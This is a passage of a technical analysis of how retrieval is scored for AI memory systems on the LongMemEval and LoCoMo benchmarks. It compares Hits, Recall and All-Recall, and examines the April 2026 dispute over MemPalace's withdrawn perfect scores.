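Sibyl's *LongMemEval Results*, a report on another memory system, gives contrary evidence. It says that "the original LongMemEval offline runner" mislabelled hit@k as recall@k, but it is unclear whether this means Wu and colleagues' code or an earlier script of Sibyl's own. Recall@k in the LongMemEval paper is therefore probably All-Recall@k, though the paper's text does not confirm this.

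The strict criterion isn't always better. Suppose a user mentions owning two bikes in March and three in May, and later asks how many bikes they have. A search that returns only the May session scores 1 on Hits, 1/2 on Recall and 0 on All-Recall, yet that session is enough to answer the question. For the airline question, by contrast, a single flight is almost useless.

### One run, two headline numbers

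Sibyl's developers tested their system on the S version. Sibyl stores each session as one item and combines vector search with links in a graph, without using a language model to extract facts or reorder results. Over all 500 questions, Hits@5 was 100%, Recall@5 was 96.96%, and Recall@10 was 98.90%. The developers publish both Hits@5 and Recall@5 and warn against reading the Hits@5 score as "100% recall".

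| Question type | Questions | Sibyl Hits@5 | Sibyl Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session, user's statement | 70 | 100% | 100% |
| One session, assistant's statement | 56 | 100% | 100% |
| One session, user's preference | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Several sessions | 133 | 100% | 95.3% |
| Updated information | 78 | 100% | 98.7% |
| Times and dates | 133 | 100% | 94.0% |

The report doesn't give All-Recall@5, but the other two scores limit its possible values. A Recall of 96.96% over 500 questions means that missing sessions lowered the total by about 15 points, with each question worth one point. If every affected question had two gold sessions and missed one, about 30 questions were incomplete and All-Recall@5 was about 94%. With up to six gold sessions per question, it could be anywhere from 82% to 96%.

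Grove shows how scoring by Hits instead of Recall can change which questions look hard. It missed three of 470 questions, for a Hits@5 of 99.36%. The misses were on one question about a user's preference, one about a date and one about a user's statement. Grove scored 100% on questions that need several sessions, which are among Sibyl's weakest when scored by Recall.

Hits@5 also leaves little room to measure progress on the S version. In Grove's tests, plain vector search over whole sessions with a small embedding model reached 96.17%, and the full system scored about three points higher, a gain of 15 questions. MemPalace, another memory program, advertises an "R@5" of 96.6%, which is in the same range. Wu and colleagues' plain vector search over sessions scored only 70.6% at the same cutoff, but they used the M version, which has ten times as many sessions, and probably the stricter metric,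 so their figure can't be meaningfully compared with Grove's.

Sibyl's two most recent full runs both had a Hits@5 of 100%, while Recall@5 rose from 96.67% to 96.96%. The developers tested their changes on the same 500 questions they report. In a later trial, not included in the published score, they added groups of related words for topics such as food delivery, furniture and yoga, which raised Recall@5 to 97.35%. Rules like these can fit the benchmark's particular questions, so part of the gain may not carry over to other people's chats.

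The number of questions also varies. Sibyl counted all 500, including the 30 that Wu and colleagues leave out. Including them probably made little difference, since even if Sibyl scored 1 on each, its Recall@5 on the other 470 would be 96.8%. *FluctlightDB* (2026), a paper on a database for AI agents, also uses all 500 and reports "session recall@8" of 97.6%, or 488 questions. This could be either Hits or All-Recall, because both give a whole number of successes and the paper's definition, whether the gold sessions appear in the top K, fits both. Eight sessions are also about a sixth of the history.

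| Source | Name of the score | What it measures | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Recall@5, Recall@10 | probably All-Recall | 470 |
| Grove | R@5 | Hits | 470 |
| Sibyl | recall@5 | Recall | 500 |
| FluctlightDB | session recall@8 | Hits or All-Recall | 500 |

Steel-memory would use fewer than 470 questions. Its index contains only the user's messages, so it also skips questions whose evidence is only in the assistant's replies.

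### Sessions or rounds

Wu and colleagues used the M version to test how much text a memory system should store as one item. They separate the value, the text the reader model receives, from the key, the text the search compares with the question. The simplest system uses the same text for both. Their better version uses Llama 3.1 8B to extract facts about the user from the chat and adds them to the front of the key. The reader model still receives the original session or round.

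These are the results with the added facts. Recall is the paper's own score.

| | 5 rounds | 5 sessions | 10 rounds | 10 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 64.4% | 73.2% | 78.4% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o accuracy | 65.7% | 71.4% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B accuracy | 63.8% | 58.8% | 68.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | 56.6% | 53.0% | 57.2% | 49.0% |

Recall is higher for sessions than for rounds at both cutoffs. But both Llama models answer better from rounds at both cutoffs, by 8 to 10 points at k = 10. GPT-4o answers better from sessions at k = 5 and from rounds at k = 10, where the difference is two points.

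The right sessions are easier to find than the right rounds because the system searches only 500 sessions, rather than all the rounds in them. A session also counts as found no matter where in it the evidence appears.

The same k gives the reader much more text when the retrieved items are sessions than when they are rounds. A session in the M version averages about 3,000 tokens, so ten sessions have about 30,000. If a session has five rounds, ten rounds have about 6,000. Ten sessions are more likely to include the evidence, but the reader has to find it among five times as much text, nearly all of it irrelevant.

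The effect is clearest for Llama 3.1 8B. Going from five sessions to ten raised recall by 13 points but lowered the model's accuracy by four. GPT-4o handles long inputs better, but its accuracy also fell slightly, from 71.4% to 70.0%. Its best accuracy with sessions (71.4%) is only three questions in 500 below its best with rounds (72.0%), though the rounds take up less of its input.

Some of the paper's other figures are less reliable. Wu and colleagues report that adding facts to the keys raised recall by 9.4% on average, a relative increase equal to about 6.5 percentage points. An appendix comparing embedding models also gives the system without added facts higher scores than the main results do. With rounds, its Recall@5 is 66.0% in the appendix and 58.2% in the main results, although the model is the same. If the appendix figure is right, adding facts slightly lowered recall on rounds.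 Sessions have higher recall than rounds in both sets of figures.

When the keys were session summaries, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55.4% with five sessions to 25.2% with ten, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose slightly. The drop looks like the result of a failed run, but the paper doesn't explain it.

### The same number of tokens

A fairer comparison gives every system the same amount of text instead of the same number of items. With 6,000 tokens, a system could return two average sessions or about ten rounds. If the airline question depends on flights in three different sessions, a system that returns rounds can supply them all, but one that returns whole sessions can't, however good its search.

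Wu and colleagues also compared sessions and rounds by plotting accuracy against the number of retrieved tokens. GPT-4o did significantly better with rounds. Llama 3.1 8B did about equally well with both, although at k = 10 it was 8 points better with rounds. Much of that gap therefore came from the amount of text retrieved, not from how the system had divided it.

The best number of retrieved tokens depended on the reader model. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy dropped sharply beyond about 3,000 tokens, roughly one session, while GPT-4o's kept improving beyond 20,000.

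Storing only short summaries or extracted facts fits more items into the same budget, but it lowered accuracy because the summaries and facts left out details the questions asked about. Extracted facts did help on questions that combine several sessions, possibly because they present the same kind of information from each session in the same form.

A token budget can also replace k in the retrieval score. *HeadMem* (2026) uses a language model's own attention heads to select text from a history. On the S version, it limits every retrieval method to 2,048 tokens per question, which is about 2% of the history and slightly less than one average session. An evidence turn counts as found if the method selected at least half of its tokens. The score is the fraction of a question's evidence turns found, which is still Recall in the sense used here.

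The score allows comparison between methods that return whole sessions, rounds or fragments, but the 50% rule is arbitrary, and the half that a method selects may not include the fact. *HeadMem* averages over the 479 questions with labelled evidence turns. This is nine more than the 470 answerable questions, so at least nine unanswerable questions must also have labelled turns.

### What the reader loses

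The repository includes an oracle retrieval file in which each history contains only the evidence sessions. Wu and colleagues compared readers' answers given this file with their answers given the whole S history. They also tested each reader with Chain-of-Note, an instruction to write down the relevant information and then reason from the notes.

| Reader | Evidence sessions | Evidence sessions, with notes | Whole history | Whole history, with notes |
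|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.0% | 92.4% | 60.6% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4% | 84.8% | 33.4% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0% | 71.0% | 45.4% | 42.0% |

GPT-4o got 13% of the questions wrong when given exactly the right sessions, or 7.6% with notes. These are reading errors, which no retriever could have prevented. Llama 3.1 8B got 29% wrong, and notes did not help.

GPT-4o answered questions more accurately from retrieved rounds than from a full chat history. It got 72.0% right with ten rounds retrieved from the 1.5 million tokens of the M version, and at most 64.0% right with all 115,000 tokens of the S version.

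The oracle test understates how often the reader model answers wrongly under ordinary conditions, because it removes the irrelevant sessions that a real search also returns. Wu and colleagues examined their best system on the M version, with ten rounds supplied to the reader. In 15% to 19% of cases, depending on the reader, the search found all the evidence but the answer was wrong. These cases made up 40% to 50% of all errors. Even 15% is about twice GPT-4o's 7.6% error rate in the oracle test.

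The size of the gold unit also affects an oracle test. *State of the Art Results in Agentic Memory*, a post by Emergence AI, a company that builds AI agents, reports that GPT-4o scored 82% when it received only the relevant turns. The company's own system, which gave the model more of the surrounding conversation, scored 83% to 86%. A message can be hard to interpret without the ones around it, so the gold turns alone are not necessarily the best input. The comparison is loose because the company also changed the instructions to the model.

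These GPT-4o results are from 2024, and current models read better. The closest figure for 2026 is from CortexDB, a company that sells a memory database. Its system answered 93.8% of the questions correctly with Claude Opus 4.6 as the reader. The system had to find the evidence itself among about 50 sessions, unlike in an oracle test. Even so, its search and reading errors together came to 6.2%, less than GPT-4o's reading errors alone. The histories were cleaned between the two tests, which may account for a little of the difference.

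In most of CortexDB's errors on questions about time, the system had retrieved the evidence, but the model put the events in the wrong order. TechEmpower's *Structural Memory Evaluation*, which tested a version of MemPalace, attributes that system's remaining gap to how faithfully the memory software passes the right context to the model, rather than to the model's reasoning. Session-level recall can't distinguish these explanations, because it is the same whether the software passes on the whole session or loses part of it.

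## A disputed perfect score: MemPalace on LongMemEval and LoCoMo

A public dispute in April 2026 centred on session-level recall. The developers of MemPalace, a free memory program, announced perfect scores on LongMemEval and on LoCoMo, a benchmark built on ten long conversations. Eight days later, they removed both scores from their public comparisons. The scores measured retrieval, but many readers took them for the share of questions answered correctly.

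### The launch and the corrections

MemPalace stores a user's conversations word for word and searches them by vector similarity. It is named after an ancient technique for remembering things by placing them around an imagined building, and it sorts memories into "wings" for people and projects and "rooms" for topics. The actress Milla Jovovich and Ben Sigman, who runs a Bitcoin lending company, released it. According to HackerNoon's *Resident Evil Star Milla Jovovich Shipped an AI Memory System* (2026), Sigman announced it on X on April 6, claiming "a perfect score on the standard benchmark". He listed 100% on LongMemEval, 100% on LoCoMo, and more than twice the score of a rival, Mem0, on ConvoMem. He also said the program needed no API key or cloud service. Within two weeks it had over 47,000 stars on GitHub.

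A GitHub user called dial481 then posted a long critique as issue 29 in the project's repository. The author disclosed that they were working on a different AI memory project, and so had a reason to look for faults. But anyone could check the main objections against MemPalace's own files:

- The LongMemEval scores measured retrieval, while the published results they appeared to beat measured correct answers.
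- The developers reached 100% on LongMemEval by writing fixes for three particular questions.
- The search behind the 100% on LoCoMo returned every session in the conversation.
- Both perfect scores relied on paid calls to Claude, so "no API key" did not apply to them.

MemPalace's *MemPal Benchmark Results* (2026) had already disclosed the LoCoMo problem and the three fixes, which it describes as "teaching to the test", but Sigman's post mentioned neither the problem nor the fixes.

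MemPalace's *History, Corrections, and Public Notices* (2026) records two rounds of corrections. On April 7, Jovovich and Sigman withdrew claims about text compression and about a 34% gain from the palace structure. They stood by the 100% score on LongMemEval but admitted that the public scripts did not include the code for it. On April 14, after a further issue, they removed both perfect scores and the comparisons with rivals from the project's public pages, and thanked dial481 for the audit. The headline figure became 96.6% on LongMemEval.

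### What the 96.6% measures

The 96.6% comes from the S version of LongMemEval, which has about 48 sessions per question. MemPalace's test turns each session into one vector with a small, widely used embedding model and returns the five sessions closest to the question, without having a model write an answer. The score is Hits@5, which the developers call "R@5".

The palace structure does not contribute to this score either. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) attributes the score to storing the full text and to the default embedding model of ChromaDB, the database MemPalace uses. Hits@5 fell to 89.4% when the search used MemPalace's rooms and to 84.2% when it used the program's compressed text.

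*Inside the MemPalace*, a test by the advertising group WPP, also found no benefit from the structure. On HotpotQA questions, MemPalace found the right sentences in its top five results 83.8% of the time, compared with 84.8% for plain vector search with the same embedding model. WPP concluded that the 96.6% "did not hold up", but its test can't refute that score because it used different questions, a different pool and different gold items.

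The results by question type show the effect of counting any gold session as a success. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Question type | Questions | Successes | Hits@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several sessions | 133 | 131 | 98.5% |
| Updated information | 78 | 77 | 98.7% |
| Times and dates | 133 | 128 | 96.2% |
| One session, user's statement | 70 | 67 | 95.7% |
| One session, user's preference | 30 | 28 | 93.3% |
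| One session, assistant's statement | 56 | 52 | 92.9% |
| All | 500 | 483 | 96.6% |

(The developers print 99.0% for updated information, but no whole number of successes out of 78 gives that figure.)

The questions that need the most evidence have some of the highest scores. The overall score is 94.2% on question types with a single gold session and 97.7% on the other three types. When a question has several gold sessions, the search has several chances to find one, and finding just one earns full credit. Sibyl's Recall@5 had the opposite pattern.

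MemPalace's scoring script also computes All-Recall@5, but the developers' record does not include the result. The published counts are consistent with any value from 29% to 96.6%. If each of the 133 questions about several sessions had exactly two gold sessions, and the search found each one independently, then missing both on two questions would mean it found a given session 88% of the time and both on 77% of these questions. This is a rough estimate, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

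The lowest score in the table, 92.9%, is also the most misleading. The 56 questions it covers ask about something the assistant said, but the test indexed only the user's messages. Those messages were usually enough to identify the right session, so the search counted as successful even though the assistant's reply was missing from the index. When TechEmpower indexed the histories the same way in its own version of MemPalace, the reader answered only 32% of these questions correctly, compared with 98% when it had the complete evidence sessions.

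### What a random search would score

A retrieval score means little unless it is compared with the score from random selection. If there is one gold session among 48, a system that picks 5 sessions at random has a 5/48 chance of finding it, or 10.4%. If there are two, the chance of missing both is 43/48 × 42/47, so the chance of finding at least one is 19.9%. The chance of finding both is 5/48 × 4/47, or 0.9%.

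| Gold sessions | Hits@5 | Recall@5 | All-Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 19.9% | 10.4% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 28.6% | 10.4% | 0.06% |
| 6 | 50.3% | 10.4% | 0% |

A random search's expected Recall@k is k divided by the size of the pool, however many gold sessions there are. Its expected Hits@k rises with each extra gold session, so Hits@5 is easiest to satisfy by chance on the questions with the most evidence to find. With six gold sessions, a random search succeeds on Hits@5 half the time, but no search can succeed on All-Recall@5 because five results cannot include all six sessions.

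MemPalace's 96.6% is far above all these levels, so luck does not explain it. Plain vector search does well here because there are few sessions to choose from, and most of the wrong ones are on unrelated topics.

Pool size explains the 34% gain that the developers first attributed to the palace structure. They tested the search on about 22,000 stored memories, using four progressively smaller pools. An earlier copy of MemPalace's project page gives the scores.

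| Where the system searched | R@10 |
|---|---|
| All memories | 60.9% |
| The right wing | 73.1% |
| The right wing and category of memory | 84.8% |
| The right wing and room | 94.8% |

Each filter removes wrong answers before the search begins, so the score would rise even without better ranking. The gain also depends on knowing in advance which wing and room hold the memory. In their April 7 note, Jovovich and Sigman called the claim misleading because filtering by label is a standard feature of vector databases.

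### A hundred per cent on LoCoMo

LoCoMo's pools are even smaller, with 19 to 32 sessions in each of its ten conversations. A random choice of 10 would find 38% of the gold sessions, averaged over the conversations.

This calculation assumes that MemPalace's LoCoMo score is the fraction of gold sessions found, which the published figures support. In one configuration, the search found no gold session for 11.0% of questions, so Hits would have been 89.0%, but the reported scores were 75.6% at k = 5 and 84.8% at k = 10. The developers therefore seem to use "R@k" for Recall on LoCoMo and for Hits on LongMemEval in the same document.

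| What the system searched | Pool | Chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single turns, top 10 | about 590 | 1.7% | 48.0% |
| Sessions, top 10 | 19 to 32 | 38% | 60.3% |
| Sessions, top 10, with keyword matching | 19 to 32 | 38% | 88.9% |
| Sessions, top 50, reordered by Claude Sonnet | 19 to 32 | 100% | 100% |

The figure of 590 turns per conversation comes from memini, another memory program, which scores LoCoMo by turn. Searching turns produced the lowest score in the table, 48.0%, but this is arguably better than the 60.3% for sessions because it covers 47% of the distance between chance and a perfect score, compared with 36% for sessions.

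The keyword version covers 82% of that distance. Its developers improved it by ignoring people's names when matching. Both speakers' names appear in every session of a LoCoMo conversation, so matching on them raised every session's score equally. Without the names, words such as "research" and "career" decided the ranking. The developers report no score on held-out LoCoMo questions, so some of this gain may be specific to these ten conversations.

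With a cutoff of 50, the search returns every session, so the score is 100% whatever the ranking. In their own record, the developers call the result "structurally guaranteed", which means that all 50 places counted. Claude Sonnet's reordering of the sessions therefore made no difference, and a random shuffle would also have scored 100%. Both issue 29 and the April 14 correction describe the result as a test of how well Sonnet reads a whole conversation, but that would be true only if the score counted just the first few sessions after Sonnet had reordered them. The errors in LoCoMo's answer key, which issue 29 also raised, would limit a system's answer accuracy but not this score.

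A cutoff of 50 would also give nearly every system a perfect score on LongMemEval's S version, which has about 48 sessions per question.

### Three questions, three fixes

MemPalace's plain search missed 17 of LongMemEval's 500 questions. The developers examined the failures, changed the system, and scored each new version on the same 500 questions.

| Version | Claude Haiku reorders results | Hits@5 | Missed |
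|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vector search | no | 96.6% | 17 |
| Bonus for words shared with the question | no | 97.8% | 11 |
| Bonus for sessions near the date in question | no | 98.4% | 8 |
| The same | yes | 98.8% | 6 |
| Rules that detect preferences | yes | 99.4% | 3 |
| Fixes for the last three questions | yes | 100% | 0 |

Reordering works especially well under Hits@5 because Claude reads the top 20 sessions and has to move only one gold session into the top five.

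The developers wrote one fix for each of the last three questions.

- One question contained a phrase in quotation marks. The system now cuts a session's distance from the question by 60% if it contains the exact phrase.
- One mentioned a person called Rachel. Sessions that contain a name from the question now get a 40% cut.
- One was about a high school reunion. The system now looks for wording such as "I still remember" and "when I was in high school", and stores an extra note about what follows.

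Matching quoted phrases and names could help with other people's chats too, but the rule about high school looks written for one question. The developers wrote that they did not know whether the fixes would generalise, because they had tested them on the same questions they used for tuning. When they replaced Claude with MiniMax's M2.7, Hits@5 was 99.2%, or four misses, so results on the last few questions also depend on which model does the reordering.

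They then split the benchmark into 50 questions for tuning and 450 for a final test. The last version, without Claude, scored 98.4% on the 450. They give the count as 442, which would be 98.2%, while 443 would match the reported score. MemPalace's project page now presents 98.4% as the honest estimate of how the improved system would do on new questions.

However, the developers had already scored every earlier version on the 450 questions and written rules in response to the misses, including 16 patterns for detecting preferences. At least one of the three fixed questions was probably also among the 450, unless someone deliberately put all three in the tuning set, because a random draw of 50 questions from 500 would include all three only about once in 1,000 draws. Counting all three as misses would lower the score by at most 0.7 points. The effect of the earlier rules is harder to estimate.

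The developers also argue that the fixes are "real, not overfit", because the score fell by only 1.6 points, from 100% on all 500 questions to 98.4% on the 450. But Claude reordered the results only in the first run, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of new questions. The best earlier version without Claude is a closer comparison, and it also scored 98.4%, on all 500 questions. By that comparison, the preference rules and the three fixes added nothing measurable.

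The 96.6% is the cleanest of MemPalace's LongMemEval scores, since the developers obtained it before they had seen any failures to tune on.

### Recall and answer accuracy in one table

At launch, MemPalace's project page ranked six systems under the heading "LongMemEval R@5". The developers' later notes on where the figures came from show that only MemPalace's own entries were retrieval scores.

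| Entry | Listed score | What the figure was |
|---|---|---|
| MemPalace with Claude | 100% | Hits@5 |
| Supermemory ASMR | about 99% | answer accuracy of an experimental system |
| MemPalace, plain search | 96.6% | Hits@5 |
| Mastra | 94.87% | answer accuracy with GPT-5-mini |
| Mem0 | about 85% | no published source |
| Zep | about 85% | no published source |

Even the accuracy figures are hard to compare, because they depend heavily on the reader model. *ZenBrain* (2026), a paper on another memory system, points out that the same Mastra memory software scored 84.23% with GPT-4o as the reader, more than ten points below the listed figure.

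The ConvoMem claim had the same fault, according to issue 29. MemPalace's 92.9% was average recall on 250 of the benchmark's more than 75,000 questions, while Mem0's 30% to 45% was answer accuracy.

MemPalace's answer accuracy on LongMemEval would have put it much lower in the table. TechEmpower measured that accuracy on 150 of the questions, using its own version of the program, and also found a Hits@5 of 92.7%.

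| What the reader received | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| Top 5 results | 56.7% |
| Top 20 results | 74.0% |
| Top 50 results | 76.0% |
| The evidence sessions (oracle retrieval, all 500 questions) | 86.8% |

When the reader received the top 5 results, answer accuracy was 36 points below Hits@5. Giving it more results closed much of the gap, so the reader could often answer but lacked the text it needed. TechEmpower also cites Celiums, another memory system, as having perfect retrieval and 62% answer accuracy.

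Dey and Viradecha give MemPalace's answer accuracy as about 67.2% but name no source, reader model or judge. The figure equals 336 correct answers out of 500, so it could come from a full run of the benchmark. TechEmpower later got 68.4% from the top five results after adding the assistant's messages to the index, which makes 67.2% plausible. Without a known source, though, it is safer not to cite 67.2% as a measurement.

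The confusion continued after the correction. Dey and Viradecha describe the mix-up, but then list Mastra's 94.9% and Mem0's newer 93.4% under "R@5" in their own table. They conclude that the gap between MemPalace's 96.6% and Mem0's 93.4% is close to statistical noise, although Mem0's figure is also answer accuracy.

*RippleMem* (2026), a paper on a rival system, made a fairer comparison on LoCoMo by running both systems with the same embedding model, reader and judge. With ten sessions per question, MemPalace answered 86.69% correctly and RippleMem 87.14%, but RippleMem gave the reader about a fifth as much text. The retrieval scores that MemPalace's developers publish would not show that difference.

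### The case for scoring retrieval alone

Retrieval scores take much less time and money to produce than answer accuracy scores. Grove's makers spent about $2.20 on models for a full LongMemEval run, and the scoring took about a second. A user reproduced MemPalace's 96.6% on a desktop computer in under five minutes. Outsiders could work out within days what the result did and did not measure, partly because it was so easy to reproduce.

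A retrieval metric also gives the same ranked list the same score every time, while answer accuracy can vary slightly between runs. *ZenBrain* reports three full runs of one system, with identical retrieved text, that produced 237, 239 and 239 correct answers out of 500. The bigger advantage of a retrieval score is that it doesn't depend on the choice of reader, which moved Mastra's result by ten points, or on the mistakes of a language model judge.

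This makes retrieval scores well suited to testing changes to the search. TechEmpower replaced MemPalace's database and got the same 96.6%, so the new database had not made the search worse. Checking this with accuracy scores would have been slower and less certain.

But retrieval scoring is slow for some memory programs because they have a language model extract facts from each session before storing it. TechEmpower's sample of 150 questions involves about 7,200 sessions, and TechEmpower estimated that processing them on its own hardware would take 18 hours with Mem0 and 150 hours with Hindsight.

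Scoring two systems by the same rule doesn't make them comparable. Hebb Mind's developers adopted MemPalace's any-session rule when testing their own memory program on *LongMemEval*, so that the two results would be directly comparable, and reported 84.4% at k = 5. But Hebb Mind stores single messages and exchanges, so its five results may all come from one session, while MemPalace's always come from five different sessions.

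## When the memory has been rewritten: scoring retrieval on LoCoMo

MemPalace stores a user's conversations word for word, so each search result is original text that is easy to check against a label. Many other memory systems have a language model rewrite the conversations into summaries or short facts, and search those instead. Benchmark labels still point to the original messages, so computing recall for such a system requires deciding which messages each rewritten memory stands for. This decision matters a lot on LoCoMo because its labels point to single messages.

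### Conversations, questions and labels

LoCoMo (Maharana et al., 2024) is a set of conversations between two named speakers, each spread over a series of chat sessions. Language models wrote the dialogues from a description of each speaker and a timeline of events in their lives, and human annotators checked and edited them. *Rethinking How to Remember* (Sun, Zhu et al., 2026) describes conversations of up to 35 sessions, averaging 300 turns and 9,000 tokens. The ten conversations in general use are longer, with about 590 turns each by memini's count. When Sun and colleagues gave a model the whole conversation, it used 16,863 tokens per question.

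LoCoMo has 1,986 questions of five types. *KITE* (2026), a paper on a memory system of the same name, gives the counts for four of the types, and the remaining questions are adversarial.

| Type | Questions | What an answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 841 | one piece of the conversation |
| Multi-hop | 282 | several pieces combined |
| Temporal | 321 | dates and the order of events |
| Open-domain | 96 | the conversation plus outside knowledge or inference |
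| Adversarial | 446 | noticing that the question is a trick |

Developers often drop the adversarial questions and keep only the other 1,540. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), a paper on another memory system, does so because the adversarial questions aren't part of the usual comparison. KITE's developers and Sun and colleagues also drop them.

That leaves about 154 questions per conversation, whereas every LongMemEval question has its own history. If a system rewrites one LoCoMo conversation badly, many answers get worse at once. Sun and colleagues found that an existing system's results varied sharply between conversations, which they attribute to differences in how people express themselves. For example, one speaker names the Pomodoro technique while another only describes working for 25 minutes and resting for 5, and a fixed set of instructions for extracting facts doesn't treat the two alike.

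Each question comes with a reference answer and a list of evidence turns. Terminal Agent's *LoCoMo Task Design* explains that the identifier "D1:3" means the third turn of the first session. Because each identifier includes the session number, the same labels can be used to score retrieval by turn or by session. If the evidence is D1:3 and D4:12, a system that returns only D1:9 has a recall of 0 by turn and 1/2 by session. MemPalace's developers scored most of their LoCoMo runs by session.

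### One set of labels, three scores

Sun and colleagues use Hits. Their paper introduces a memory system called TriMem, but first tests whether extracted facts are easier to search than the original dialogue. They compared facts from an existing system, SimpleMem, with chunks of five consecutive turns. For each question, they collected every turn that the top five items covered and checked whether any of them was a gold turn. If C is the set of covered turns and E is the set of gold turns,

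Hit@5 = 1 if C and E share at least one turn, otherwise 0.

Their main text calls the result the ratio of evidence successfully retrieved, which sounds like Recall, but the formula in their appendix gives full credit for retrieving a single evidence turn.

KITE's developers measure turn-level recall on LoCoMo without a fixed k. KITE turns each conversation into entries indexed by attributes such as topic, person, place and event, and turns each question into a set of conditions, such as "James" and "adoption". It returns all the entries that meet the conditions, however many there are. To compare it with ordinary search, its developers gave every method the same number of tokens in the reader model's input.

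Lv, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *All-Mem*, report R@5 on both LoCoMo and LongMemEval. They match by turn on LoCoMo and by session on LongMemEval, and warn against comparing the two scores.

The same search can get three different scores depending on these choices. Suppose the gold turns are D1:3, D4:12 and D4:20, and D4:12 is the only one the retrieved items cover. Hit@5 is 1, turn-level Recall is 1/3, and session-level Recall is 1/2, because the search reached session 4 but not session 1.

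The results in *All-Mem* show how far apart the two kinds of matching can be for the same systems.

| System | LoCoMo R@5, by turn | LongMemEval S R@5, by session |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vector search | 28.1% | 71.8% |
| Mem0 | 38.7% | 90.2% |
| All-Mem | 46.6% | 94.7% |

All-Mem scores about twice as high on LongMemEval as on LoCoMo, but the two scores aren't directly comparable, because five turns are less than 1% of a LoCoMo conversation and five sessions are about 10% of a LongMemEval history. The seven systems that Lv and colleagues tested for retrieval rank in the same order on both benchmarks, though the gaps at the top are narrower on LongMemEval, where they note that scores can saturate.

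KITE's results show the same contrast. Its developers built one store of memories per benchmark and changed only the search.

| Search | LoCoMo Recall, by turn | LoCoMo accuracy | LongMemEval S Recall, by session | LongMemEval S accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 73.2% | 81.3% | 84.6% | 72.4% |
| Vector search | 78.1% | 85.4% | 90.5% | 76.9% |
| Both combined | 79.9% | 87.8% | 92.8% | 78.0% |
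| KITE | 87.4% | 93.5% | 97.6% | 86.0% |

Accuracy is higher than Recall for every method on LoCoMo and lower on LongMemEval. KITE's developers say accuracy is higher on LoCoMo because its gold evidence often includes more turns than an answer needs, so a reader can answer correctly without all of them. If so, All-Recall would be too harsh on LoCoMo. The lower accuracy on LongMemEval is consistent with its more lenient session labels.

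### Tracing a memory to its source

All of these scores assume that a program can tell which turns a memory came from. Developers record this in different ways.

TriMem splits the conversation into windows of 40 turns, with each line marked by its turn identifier. A language model reads one window at a time and writes out the facts it finds. It is also instructed to list the identifiers of the turns each fact came from.

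KITE likewise stores the source session and the supporting messages with every entry, and discards entries that have no valid source.

All-Mem keeps the original text of each new memory unchanged. The search compares the question with a summary and keywords that a language model writes for that text. From time to time, the model also reorganises the store. It can split a memory that mixes topics, replace an outdated one, or merge several redundant ones into a single memory that keeps references to its sources.

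In the first two designs, a language model decides what counts as a source, and its mistakes change the retrieval score. If it lists too many turns, the system gets credit for evidence that the memory doesn't contain, and if it lists too few, the system loses credit for evidence that the memory does contain. The system can also lose credit when a speaker repeats a fact. If the fact appears in turns 3 and 9, the memory may cite turn 9 while the benchmark's label points to turn 3. KITE's check catches memories without a source, but a memory with a valid source may still omit the important detail.

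### One summary against five turns

The larger problem is that a memory covering many turns gets credit for all of them. KITE's developers give the example of a LoCoMo question that asks in which state James adopted a puppy from a shelter. The conversation mentions a puppy called Ned and a shelter in Stamford, so the reader has to know that Stamford is in Connecticut.

Suppose the evidence consists of two turns. In D4:7, James says he has adopted Ned, and in D4:15 he says Ned's shelter was in Stamford. One system returns a summary of turns 1 to 20 of that session: "James has adopted a puppy, Ned, and enjoys taking him for long walks." Another returns five individual turns, including D4:15 but not D4:7.

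| | One summary of 20 turns | Five single turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gold turns covered | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Hits | 1 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1/2 |
| All-Recall | 1 | 0 |
| Precision, by turn | 2/20 | 1/5 |
| Mentions Stamford | no | yes |

The summary has perfect scores on Hits, Recall and All-Recall, but it doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. The five turns score lower on two of those three metrics, even though the question can be answered from them.

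The summary has low precision because it covers many turns, but its fault is that it omits Stamford. A summary that mentioned Stamford would also have a precision of 2/20, because precision doesn't depend on the summary's content.

The summary also takes up only one of the five places in the results. Five summaries like it would cover 100 turns, about a sixth of the conversation. The table below gives the Recall@5 of a random search on a 590-turn conversation, assuming that the memories don't overlap.

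| Turns covered by each memory | Turns covered by five | Expected Recall@5 by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 25 | 4.2% |
| 20 | 100 | 16.9% |
| 40 | 200 | 33.9% |

Two systems with the same Recall@5 on LoCoMo can therefore retrieve results that cover very different numbers of turns. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, five chunks always cover 25 turns, but five facts may cover fewer or many more. They conclude that facts are easier to search. They may be right, since a fact leaves out the surrounding chatter and can match a question more precisely. But Hit@5 doesn't show how much of the advantage came from coverage. To determine that, they would need to report the average number of turns per fact.

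Their own tests suggest the risk is real. When they gave the language model longer windows, it sometimes dropped minor facts and sometimes combined several into one bloated entry, even though they had told it not to. A bloated entry is a worse memory, but it covers more turns, so it is more likely to count as a hit.

Merging raises the same question for All-Mem. Without the merging step, its R@5 on LoCoMo fell from 46.6% to 44.0%. If retrieving a merged memory counts as retrieving all of its sources, some of that difference could come from extra coverage. Coverage probably doesn't explain all of it, because answer F1, which doesn't depend on source labels, also fell, from 52.2 to 49.0.

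Scoring by source turns doesn't work for profiles. TriMem writes a profile of each speaker that combines all the facts about them, such as their job, hobbies and character. It gives the reader model the profiles of the people named in the facts it retrieves. In a conversation between two people, two profiles draw on nearly everything, so counting their source turns as retrieved would bring Recall close to 100% on almost every question. Sun and colleagues left profiles out of their retrieval test. The profiles are still useful, since average F1 fell by 3 to 5 points without them, depending on the reader model.

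### Returning the original text

One solution is to give the reader the source turns along with the memory. TriMem searches the facts, then follows their identifiers back to the original dialogue and adds it to the reader's input. All-Mem also attaches the original text. Such a system deserves credit for the source turns because the reader receives them.

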